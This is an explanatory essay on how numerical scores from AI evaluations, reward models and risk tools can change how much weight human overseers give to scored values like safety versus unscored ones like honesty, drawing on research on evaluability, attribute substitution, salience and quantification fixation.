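# How numerical scores from AI systems change the weight people give to different values

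## What does it mean for a score to change the weight of a value?

People who oversee AI systems or use them to make decisions often see a number for one of the things they care about and no number for the rest. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see the predicted risk of a new arrest as a percentage, but hear only a lawyer's description of what jail would do to the defendant's family. The percentage is meant to correct the judge's estimate of the risk, and it may do so. It may also lead the judge to give risk more weight relative to the family's hardship, even if the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Researchers in psychology, economics, political science and computer science have studied versions of this second effect, mostly in people who were not supervising advanced AI.

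An overseer is anyone who judges, approves or corrects an AI system's outputs, or who makes the final decision with its advice. Suppose an overseer's company has trained two models, A and B, and she must approve one for release. She has a safety score for each model from a set of automated tests. Her only evidence about honesty is the impressions of a few testers, who talked to both models for some days and thought that A bluffs when it does not know an answer, while B mostly admits it. Safety is her scored value, the consideration she sees as a number, and honesty is her unscored value, which she has to judge from words, impressions or experience.

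### The scores that overseers see

Some scores are risk predictions, which estimate the chance that a particular bad thing will happen. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, built two typical ones. The first predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released, and the second predicted whether a loan applicant would default. Each gave a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommended decision.

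A reward model is trained on human judgments to give an AI output a single number for quality, and developers use it to train other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a procedure in which people compare answers, developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, and developers then adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Under the usual statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 1 and 3 or 101 and 103, so a reward score means very little on its own. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score reflects whatever the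 raters responded to in the answers they saw, which may or may not be what an overseer means by "quality".

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. It usually produces a rate, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A dashboard is a screen that shows several such numbers, often with trend lines or traffic-light colours, and whoever builds it decides which values get a number.

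None of these numbers contains an instruction about how much the thing it measures should count. The overseer supplies that herself.

### A weighted rule

A simple rule makes this part of her decision explicit. She chooses A if

w_s × (A's lead on the scored value) + w_u × (A's lead on the unscored value) > 0

and otherwise chooses B. The two w's are weights. A weight is how much a given difference on one value counts in the decision, relative to differences on other values. Real overseers do not do this sum, and some of them treat safety as a bar that a model must clear before anything else matters. But the rule is enough to show where a score can get in.

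Suppose she first judged safety and honesty from the testers' notes, on ten-point scales, and the safety numbers arrived a day later. On the first day, she thought A led by 2 points on safety and trailed by 3 on honesty. With both weights at 1, A's total lead is 2 − 3 = −1, so B wins. On the second day, after seeing the safety numbers, she picks A.

She may have picked A because a point of safety now counts for more. The numbers matched the lead of 2 she already believed in, but seeing them raised her safety weight to 1.6, so the sum becomes 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. This is a weight effect, where the score changes the decision by changing how much a value counts, without changing her beliefs. Or she may have picked A because she now thinks it is safer than she had supposed. Her weights are still equal, but the numbers raised her estimate of the lead from 2 to 3.5, so the sum becomes 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.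 This is a belief effect, where the score changes the decision by changing what she thinks is true.

| What the score changed | Safety weight | Estimated safety lead | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | −1 | B |
| Weight only | 1.6 | 2 | 0.2 | A |
| Belief only | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | A |
| A little of each | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.125 | A |

In the last row, both the weight and the estimate change. A weight of 1.25 with the old estimate would have left B ahead by half a point, and so would an estimate of 2.5 with the old weight. Together they change the choice, and there is no good way to say which one was responsible.

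The decision depends only on the ratio of the weights. People choose A whenever the ratio of safety to honesty is above 3 to 2, so cutting the honesty weight to 0.625 and leaving safety at 1 has the same effect as raising safety to 1.6 and leaving honesty at 1. A number for safety might make people give more weight to safety or less weight to honesty, and either change affects the decision in the same way.

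A weight also has to apply to a difference of a definite size. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide to comparing policy options, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if every car on their list is about equally safe, safety should have little weight in their choice. The guide gives the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, so the weight has to reflect the size of the gap between them. In the overseer's rule, a point has a fixed size, so the lead reflects the gap instead. If the tests showed her that A and B were almost equally safe, safety would matter less to her choice, but the change would be a belief effect, because a point of safety would still be worth the same to her.

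The guidance also shows how changing the weights alone can change a ranking. It scores four invented policy options on four criteria, then changes the weights from 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent to 20, 60, 10 and 10. The leading option's total falls from 85 points to 82.5, the runner-up's rises from 78.5 to 83, and the two swap places.

Asking the overseer how important safety is to her, before and after she sees the scores, may not reveal a change in the weight she gives it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that varied the range between the worst and best outcomes on an attribute. If the attribute's scale runs from its worst outcome to its best, changing that range should change the attribute's weight. People's direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Their weights did respond when they judged trade-offs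 or swings from worst to best, though less than the theory requires. People asked about "importance" therefore seem to report something other than the weight that a decision rule needs.

### Why choices cannot tell the two apart

A colleague who sees only that the overseer switched from B to A cannot know whether her weights or her beliefs changed. Watching her choose between a hundred pairs of models might not settle it. Suppose the score leads her to see every safety gap as 1.6 times as large as she otherwise would have. She will then make the same choices as a second overseer who sees the gaps as before but gives safety 1.6 times the weight, because the rule multiplies the weight by the gap and the choices depend only on the product. Some other changes of belief would leave a different pattern, but the colleague could recognise it only by assuming in advance how her beliefs respond to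 scores.

Decision theory has a general form of this problem. In the standard theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its worth to her and adding the results. Someone who turns down a bet that pays if it rains may think rain is unlikely, or may have less use for money on a wet day. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), recovering a person's beliefs requires either assuming that worth does not vary with the state of the world, an assumption the paper calls conceptually awkward, or going well beyond ordinary data on choices.

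In one small experiment that Green and Chen review, 83 law students passed simulated sentences, and those who saw a risk assessment gave a high-risk defendant more time and a low-risk defendant less. The students may have given risk more weight, but the same result would also be expected if they cared about risk exactly as much as before and now had sharper estimates of it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to know what people believed about the risk as well as what they decided, so Green and Chen collected risk estimates alongside decisions in their own experiment with laypeople.

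Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, draws the same distinction in earlier research on how news stories shift opinion, calling the two processes "importance change" and "content change". A report that presents a Ku Klux Klan rally as a threat to public order may lead one reader to give public order more weight (importance change), and may give another reader, who had never connected rallies with disorder, a new reason to oppose the rally (content change). In his experiment on attitudes to social welfare, framing changed opinions through both processes among people who followed politics moderately, but only through importance change among those who followed it closely. He tested verbal frames rather than numbers, so the result does not transfer directly to scores. It does suggest that the same message can affect different people through different processes, which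 an average over many overseers could hide.

Belief effects can also apply to the value that has no number. The overseer might reason that a model which tests well for safety is probably more honest than the testers thought. Or she might compare the safety figures with the testers' notes and decide that a few days of conversation is weak evidence for a gap as large as 3. If she lowers the honesty gap to 1.9, A wins by a tenth of a point at equal weights. To the colleague, she would seem to care less about honesty, but she cares about it as much as before and is only less sure of the facts.

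### Anchoring and over-reliance

Two better-known effects are easy to confuse with a change of weight. The first is anchoring, in which seeing a number moves a person's rating on the same scale toward it, even if the number carries no information. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts experiments in which Englich and colleagues (2006) gave experienced legal professionals random, irrelevant numbers before asking them for a sentence. Their sentences moved toward those numbers, even in an experiment where the participants generated the number themselves by throwing two dice.

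With AI advice the pull is harder to interpret, because the number usually does carry information. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a break of two weeks, with an AI estimate on view. A standard measure in such studies is the "weight of advice":

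(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The measure of how far advice shifts someone's estimate is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it outright. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, which they call moderate anchoring. But they also note that moving halfway toward advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view, so the size of the shift does not by itself show that the experts erred.

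In that measure, "weight" means the weight given to a source of evidence about one quantity, not the weight of a value. The pathologists were estimating a tumour percentage and had nothing to trade off against it. In the release decision, an overseer who put A's safety lead at 2 points, saw test results that put it at 5, and moved halfway would end at 3.5. This change is the belief effect from the worked example, and it does not determine how many points of honesty a point of safety is worth.

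The second effect is over-reliance on a machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it as behaviour: accepting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. They keep it apart from trust, which is a state of mind. Rosbach and colleagues counted one form of it, cases in which an expert had been right alone and then gave way to a wrong AI estimate, and found a rate of about 7%. A close relative is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. (Some researchers file anchoring under automation bias as well, so the labels overlap in the literature.)

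A weight effect can occur without any of this. Suppose the safety tests are flawless, A's lead really is 2, and the overseer reads every page of the testers' notes and decides for herself. Her safety weight can still rise from 1 to 1.6. She has not accepted a wrong output or discounted contrary evidence, since notes about honesty do not contradict a number about safety. Suppose instead that she believes, because of a faulty test, that the lead is 3.5 when it is 2. She has over-relied on the test, and a better test would correct her mistake. A better test would not reverse the first overseer's change in weight, which may not need correcting, since she may have been giving safety too little weight before.

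In another route, which falls between the others, people face a personal penalty for mistakes made against an algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this formally. Suppose a judge considers wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing someone equally bad, each with a loss of 1. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose risk is at or below 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If the algorithm recommends jail, and blame adds 1 to the judge's loss from a wrongful release, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), or about 33%. Because of the added blame, the judge now jails a defendant whose risk they put at 40%, even after accounting for all the information in the recommendation.

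The judge's belief is the same on both sides of that comparison, so a change in belief can't explain the difference. Nor can a heavier weight on risk, because the effect reverses when the algorithm recommends release. If the judge faces the same extra penalty for wrongly jailing someone against that advice, the threshold rises to about 67% and the judge becomes more lenient than with no algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory and did not run an experiment to measure how large these penalties are, but they point out that people can read a bare risk score as an implicit recommendation. A safety score might work the same way. An overseer who approves the model with the lower score can expect to have to explain herself if something goes wrong, and that prospect could decide her choice even if she hasn't changed her mind about either model or about what honesty is worth.

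## Why might attributes that are easy to judge count for more?

In the release decision, raising the safety weight from 1 to 1.6 was enough to move the overseer from B to A, but the weighted rule doesn't explain why seeing a number would cause such a rise. Psychology and economics offer three possible explanations. People may give more weight to whatever they can easily recognise as good or bad (evaluability), answer an easier question than the one they face (attribute substitution), or give more weight to whatever stands out (salience). Researchers developed all three by studying shoppers, students and people rating bets, so applying them to overseers of AI is an extrapolation.

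### Evaluability

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 university students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the like-new one and about $20 if it was the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the like-new dictionary and $27 for the torn one.

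Judging each option alone is separate evaluation, and judging options side by side is joint evaluation. Hsee's explanation for the reversal is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, so students who saw only one dictionary judged it by its cover. Students who saw both could see that one had twice as many entries, so they gave more weight to the number of entries. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a given level of an attribute is good or bad. In Hsee's account, an attribute that is hard to evaluate alone has less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation.

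The $4 gap between the two groups who saw a single dictionary could have been chance (p = 0.1). The evidence is much stronger for the shift between the two ways of judging, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

In this study, the attribute with a precise number lost influence. People who saw only one dictionary were affected more by "the cover is torn" than by "20,000 entries", although the number is more exact. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) makes the same point with money. Everyone knows what a dollar is, but a traveller who hears that a hotel room in an unfamiliar country costs $50 may not know whether that is a good price. Similarly, an overseer who learns that a model scored 71 on a test she has never heard of may not know whether that is a good score.

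The effect can also occur when both attributes are numbers. In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a specialised language. The other had a grade average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered, on average, $32,700 to the first or $26,800 to the second. Those who saw both offered $31,200 to the first and $33,200 to the second. The students' university used the same grading scale, so they knew what a 4.9 meant, but few could have said whether 10 programs was a lot.

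#### What a bare number does

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how much a number affects the judgments of people who cannot interpret it. They asked 294 students to act as admissions officers and rate a foreign applicant, Jane, on her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one score for Jane on an exam in her home country. All the students learned that higher scores were better and that the exam was a good measure of potential. Some learned nothing else, some also learned the average score (1,250), and some also learned the worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400).

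| What students knew about the exam | Rating if Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no other information, a 300-point difference in exam score changed Jane's rating by 0.7, which is small enough to be chance. When they knew the range of scores, the same difference changed her rating by more than 5. When they knew only the average, they gave similar ratings to the two scores below it and similar, higher ratings to the two above it. A pass mark on a safety dashboard might similarly make a model that barely passes look about as good as one that passes easily.

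Information about a scale can change what people believe as well as how much each point counts. A student who learns that 1,400 is the best possible score has good reason to think better of Jane's potential, so these ratings do not isolate the change in weight.

In Hsee's experiment with CD players, telling students the range of distortion ratings reversed which player received the higher average offer. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All 202 students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Among students who saw only one player and weren't told the range of ratings, the average offer was $212 for the low-distortion player and $256 for the 20-disc player. Hsee told other students that ratings for most players ran from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst. They offered an average of $222 for the low-distortion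 player and $177 for the 20-disc player.

Students who saw both players preferred the low-distortion one whether or not they had read the sentence giving the range. Knowing the range therefore had roughly the same effect on people judging one player as seeing a second player for comparison. This effect did not require much knowledge. On a four-point scale of whether they had any idea how good the distortion rating was, students who had read the sentence averaged 2.53, compared with 1.98 for those who had not.

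The same thing happens when one of the attributes is fairness. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues review an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each side $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the second higher. Fairness counted for more when people judged each settlement alone, even though it had no score. Without a second settlement for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a sum is good but easy to see whether the neighbour is getting more.

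#### Mode, knowledge and an innate sense of scale

Hsee later broadened the hypothesis into general evaluability theory, which is meant to predict how strongly a change in an attribute's level will change a person's judgment of it. The theory uses three factors. The first is mode, meaning whether the person judges options together or alone. The second is knowledge of the scale, such as its average or range. The third is whether people have an innate sense of the scale. They have one for temperature, so they can tell that a room is too cold without a thermometer or another room to compare it with, but they have to learn whether a half-carat diamond is large.

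People have no innate sense of what counts as a good AI safety score, so a score's influence on an overseer should depend on what she knows about the test and whether she sees other models' scores. She may be able to judge some of the evidence in the testers' notes without either. For example, if a model invented a court case and insisted it was real, she can probably tell that this is bad without knowing how often other models do it. She would find it harder to say how bad it is that a model "sometimes bluffs".

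A single number can also get its meaning from another attribute of the same option. *Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019) proposes a framework for this and supports it with 14 studies. People are more likely to compare two attributes directly when the scales look alike and the attribute they are judging is fairly easy to evaluate. An overseer who sees 92 out of 100 for safety and 78 out of 100 for helpfulness may conclude that the model is safer than it is helpful, even if the two tests have nothing in common. When the attribute is hard to evaluate and the formats differ, people are more likely to infer its level from the attribute they can judge. For example, an overseer who has only testers' notes on honesty might infer the model's honesty from its safety score. The score would then have changed what she believes about honesty, which is a belief effect.

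#### Evaluability with the facts held fixed

Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, connect evaluability to feeling by arguing that an attribute's weight is proportional to how easily and precisely a person can translate its level into a good or bad feeling. If you know only that a possible roommate is intelligent, you have a vague idea of how much you would like her, but if you know only that she is obnoxious, you have a fairly exact one. Your impression of someone who is both will therefore be closer to your impression of an obnoxious person than to your impression of an intelligent one.

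Experiments on simple bets test this idea most cleanly, because everyone who rates a bet knows all the relevant facts. In *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007) asked students in Oregon to rate the attractiveness of a bet from 0 to 20. The bet gave 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, and otherwise nothing. Its average rating was 9.4. A separate group rated the same bet, except that anyone who didn't win would lose 5 cents. The second bet is plainly worse, but its average rating was 14.9.

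Bateman and colleagues explain that when people rate a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, the odds dominate the rating because they are recognisably poor, while $9 is hard to judge by itself. Adding a possible loss of 5 cents makes $9 look large by comparison, so people give the prize more weight. They found the same pattern among British students with prizes in pounds, where adding the small loss raised the average rating from 9.28 to 13.24. In a study in New York State, multiplying the prize by ten raised the rating less than adding the 5-cent loss did.

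Enjoyment of a small risk doesn't seem to explain why people rate the bet with the 5-cent loss higher when they see only one bet. If it did, they should also prefer that bet when they see both, but 44 British students who rated the two together gave it 9.82 and the bet without the loss 13.09. The effect also extends to choices. Slovic and colleagues offered 96 students a choice between $2 and one version of the bet. A third of those offered the original bet chose it, compared with 61% of those offered the version with the loss.

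The extra 5 cents changed how much $9 counted without giving people any new information about the chance of winning or the size of the prize. This is about as close to a weight effect as an experiment can get, although the stakes were small and a bet is much simpler than a decision about an AI system.

Percentages may be especially easy to evaluate because everyone knows they run from 0 to 100. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 for a measure expected to save 150 lives and 13.6 for one expected to save 98% of 150 lives, although the second would save fewer people. Support fell to 12.9 at 95%, 11.7 at 90% and 10.9 at 85%, and only the two highest percentages did reliably better than "150 lives". Some of the difference may reflect people's beliefs about the equipment, since 98% implies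 that it nearly always works and "150 lives" doesn't. Many AI evaluations report percentages, and this evidence suggests that a 98% refusal rate would influence an overseer more than a reward score, which has no natural maximum or minimum.

### Attribute substitution

Under evaluability, the overseer tries to weigh both values but finds one easier to judge. Attribute substitution is a more drastic possibility, in which she does not really weigh them at all. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed it as a general account of intuitive judgment, which Kahneman (2002) sets out in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. When a person has to judge an attribute that is hard to assess, called the target, a related attribute comes to mind more easily. The person judges that one instead and gives the result as an answer to the original question. For example, someone estimating what proportion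 of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead consider how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

An overseer deciding which model to release might answer an easier question instead: which model has the higher safety score? If she does, she gives honesty no weight and chooses A however far it trails on honesty. If she instead gives safety 1.6 times as much weight as honesty, and A leads by 2 points on safety, she would still choose B if it led by more than 3.2 points on honesty. Much worse news about A's honesty could therefore change her choice if she only gives safety extra weight, but not if she has fully substituted the score for the decision.

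#### The Linda experiment

The best-known evidence comes from people's judgments about an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89% of the people who ranked the statements by probability put the second one higher.

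Another group ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical person of each kind, and 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, which is a reasonable order for resemblance. Across all eight statements, the two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Kahneman takes this as strong evidence that the first group judged resemblance when asked to judge probability.

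Critics have argued that the wording misleads people. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig attributed the error largely to ambiguous language and held that it disappears when people estimate frequencies, such as how many women out of a hundred like Linda are bank tellers. In 2001, Hertwig, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers ran a joint study to try to settle this. Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated that study in a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, varying whether the combined statement used "and" or "and are". Their results for Linda again supported the original effect. The replication is good evidence that the error is real, but weaker evidence about why people make it, because the case for substitution rests mostly on the match between the two sets of rankings.

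#### Warnings and expertise

Training, or a warning about the quality of the score, may not protect an overseer. In an earlier experiment with the same design, graduate students in psychology read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. They learned that the sketch came from tests of dubious validity that Tom had taken in high school, so they should have relied mainly on how many students each field has. The sketch fitted the small fields better than the large ones, so a ranking by likelihood should have run roughly opposite to a ranking by how closely Tom resembled the students in each field. Instead, the likelihood ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance ranking.

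Slovic and colleagues report something similar among professional toxicologists, who quickly rated 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good, then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The judged risks should have been uniformly low at such doses, but 95 of 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse, with a median correlation of −0.50. They seem to have relied on a general feeling about each chemical instead of judging the dose. However, with a correlation of that size, expertise could still have shaped much of their judgment, and neither study asked anyone to trade one value off against another.

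According to Kahneman, people who substitute one attribute for another understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. When they do notice, they change the answer or drop it. He thinks most people check their first answers only lightly. His example is Frederick's puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students gave the answer that comes to mind, which is that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents. An overseer who answered "which model scored higher?" instead of "which model should we release?" could therefore say sincerely that she had considered honesty.

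Kahneman distinguishes attribute substitution from anchoring. An anchor brings to mind a particular level of the attribute a person is already judging, whereas in attribute substitution the person judges a different attribute.

### Salience

An attribute is salient if it draws attention more strongly than the others present. Kahneman gives the example of a large green letter beside a small blue one. Green comes to mind first, but a person told to look for the smaller letter will notice blue. A safety score in large red digits at the top of a dashboard might draw attention in the same way, even if the overseer doesn't know what the score means.

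The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned salience into a model of choice, first for people choosing between lotteries and then for shoppers who weigh quality against price. In the version for shoppers, an attribute of an option stands out when it is far from the average for the options on offer. If a is the option's level on the attribute and ā is the average level, a standard version of the formula is

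salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

For each option, the model gives more weight to the more salient attribute, meaning the one that stands out more. The strength of this effect depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. If two attributes would otherwise count equally, the more salient one gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 1, both weights are 1 and salience has no effect. If δ is 0.6, the weights are 1.25 and 0.75.

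Suppose the overseer gives A 4 for safety and 5 for honesty, and gives B 2 for safety and 8 for honesty. A is still ahead by 2 on safety and behind by 3 on honesty. The averages across A and B are 3 for safety and 6.5 for honesty.

| Model | Safety | Honesty | Salience of safety | Salience of honesty | Total with equal weights | Total with δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 9 | 8.75 |
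| B | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10 | 8.5 |

Safety stands out more than honesty for both models, even though the honesty gap is larger in points, so safety gets a weight of 1.25 and honesty gets 0.75. Model A scores 1.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75 and model B scores 1.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5, so A wins. With equal weights, B would have won by one point.

Adding 5 points to both safety levels makes them 9 and 7. A still leads by 2, but that is a smaller share of the total, so the salience of safety drops to about 0.06 for A and 0.07 for B. Honesty now stands out more, and B wins by 15.25 to 13. Under this account, a given gap in safety counts for less when both models are already safe, even if an extra point of safety is worth just as much to the overseer.

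The formula's result also depends on where a scale's zero is. Reward scores of 1 and 3 mean the same as scores of 101 and 103, but the formula gives the first pair a sharp contrast and the second almost none. If overseers respond to reward scores as the formula describes, a developer could change the overseers' decisions by adding 100 to every score.

The formula treats a level the same whether the overseer reads it as a number or infers it from the testers' notes. The model can explain an effect of showing levels as numbers only with a further assumption, for example that a difference of 2 looks clearer in numbers than in prose.

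#### The focusing illusion

Attention might also raise an attribute's weight without any contrast between options. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* describes the focusing illusion, in which people concentrate on a single factor and so exaggerate its influence or importance. For example, healthy people may underestimate how happy disabled people are because they think about the disability, while disabled people think about their lives as a whole. The order of questions in a survey can also cause the illusion.

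In an experiment that Kahneman recounts, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with their lives in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. Students already knew how many dates they had had, but answering that question first seems to have made dating count for much more in their judgment of their lives.

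Kahneman presents this experiment as a case of attribute substitution, in which students answered a question about life with their feelings about romance. The result fits the focusing illusion just as well, because a student who was thinking about dating could have weighed everything else in life and still given dating too much weight. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which happened. The effect may also be much smaller than 0.66 suggests. Schimmack and Oishi's 2005 meta-analysis brought together other researchers' studies of question order, which found much weaker effects on life satisfaction, and often no statistically reliable effect.

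### Where the predictions differ

The three explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about a number with no reference point. Suppose the overseer sees a safety score of 71 for one model, with no average, range or second model to compare it with. If evaluability is what matters, the score should have little effect, just as Jane's exam score had little effect on students who knew nothing about the exam. Attribute substitution would not give the score much influence either, because the overseer can't tell whether 71 is good or bad, so she has no easy answer to substitute for the hard one.

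Salience could still give safety more weight. The figure may make her think more about safety, and she may then rely on whatever else she knows about the model's safety. This prediction comes from the broader idea of attention behind the focusing illusion. The formula of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer does not produce it unless she compares the model with others she remembers, because a single option is its own average and so has a salience of zero.

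When an overseer compares two models side by side, evaluability predicts that whichever attribute was harder to judge alone will gain influence. A safety score shown without any context should therefore count for more when a second score appears beside it. But if the overseer already knows the safety test well and finds honesty hard to judge, seeing both models' notes together should make honesty count for more, just as seeing both dictionaries made the number of entries count for more. Seeing both models could therefore strengthen or weaken the score's influence, depending on what she knew beforehand. This assumes that she can compare two sets of notes about as well as two numbers, which may be false, because people may find it easier to judge differences between numbers, a property called comparison fluency.

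Salience predicts that a side-by-side display will give more weight to the attribute with the larger proportional gap, even if both attributes were already easy to judge. Attribute substitution predicts that the score will gain weight, because anyone can then see at a glance which number is higher. Hsee's results with students fit the evaluability prediction best. When he gave people the range of distortion ratings, the reversal between joint and separate evaluation disappeared, although the two CD players and the contrast between them had not changed.

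Attribute substitution requires that people fail to notice what they are doing, but evaluability does not. When Hsee asked the students who had seen a single programmer whether they had any idea how good each qualification was, their answers averaged 3.7 out of 4 for the grade average and 2.1 for the programming experience. An overseer might also know that she understands the safety score better than the notes about honesty, and go by the score anyway. If she has substituted one question for another, pointing that out should be enough to make her reconsider, but if she cannot tell how serious the bluffing is, she needs information about honesty, such as how often other models bluff.

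An experimenter could separate evaluability from salience by independently varying the size of the displayed score and the information about its scale. If larger type gives safety more weight among people who know nothing about the test, attention is probably responsible. If a line of small print giving the range of typical scores has that effect, evaluability is the likelier cause, although the experimenter would also have to check whether the range changed people's beliefs about the model's safety. A dashboard that shows "71 (most models score 60 to 75)" in large red figures changes both size and information, so the experimenter could not tell which one had affected an overseer's response.

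## Does showing one attribute as a number change what people choose?

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give an attribute more weight when it appears as a number. They gave more than 23,000 people the same facts about two options and randomly chose which fact to show as a number. People chose between hotels, job candidates, charities and plans for public parks. The researchers report that in 20 of their 21 experiments, people shifted toward the option that was better on the attribute shown as a number. They call this shift quantification fixation. The other experiment tested a possible explanation for it. They preregistered all 21, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

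Earlier research gave some reason to expect the opposite. People tend to feel more sympathy when they read a story about one victim than when they read statistics about many, and those who struggle with numbers may make little use of them. On that evidence, the overseer might have given more weight to the testers' stories about a bluffing model than to its safety score.

### The hotel experiment

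In the simplest experiment, 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, imagined booking a hotel for a holiday. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had 3 stars out of 5. Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had 5 stars. Half the participants saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as a row of star symbols. The other half saw the ratings as numbers ("3.0" and "5.0") and the prices as a row of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out that each cash symbol meant about $100.

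Of the people who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so before they saw the hotels, the groups should have been similar, on average, in how much they cared about price and about quality.

The researchers found similar shifts with other choices and other displays, including words, letter grades and bars filled in proportion to a score. Some of these experiments appear only in the *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*.

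| Choice | Option | Share choosing it when its better attribute was the number | Share when its worse attribute was the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| House to view | Lower tax, longer commute | 83.4% | 68.0% |
| Restaurant | Cheaper, farther away | 85.4% | 59.4% |
| Used car | Better condition, less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% |
| Summer intern | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
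| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |

The largest shift was in choices between used cars, which were rated on condition and safety. One car scored 91 out of 100 for condition and 74 for safety, and the other had these scores reversed. When safety was shown as a number and condition as a bar, 76% of people chose the safer car, compared with 37% when the formats were swapped.

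The format also mattered in a version of the hotel experiment where each person saw only one hotel and said whether they would book it. When Hotel Luxe's rating was the number, 72.4% of people said they would book it, compared with 40.2% when its price was the number. The format made no reliable difference to bookings of Hotel Milton, although a numerical price of $100 should have helped it, so the effect of a number is less predictable when people judge a single option.

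### A baseline for comparison

The hotel experiment compares two displays, each showing only one attribute as a number. The result could mean that a numerical rating attracts people to Hotel Luxe, that a numerical price puts them off, or both. To find out which, Chang and colleagues needed to know what people choose when both attributes have the same format.

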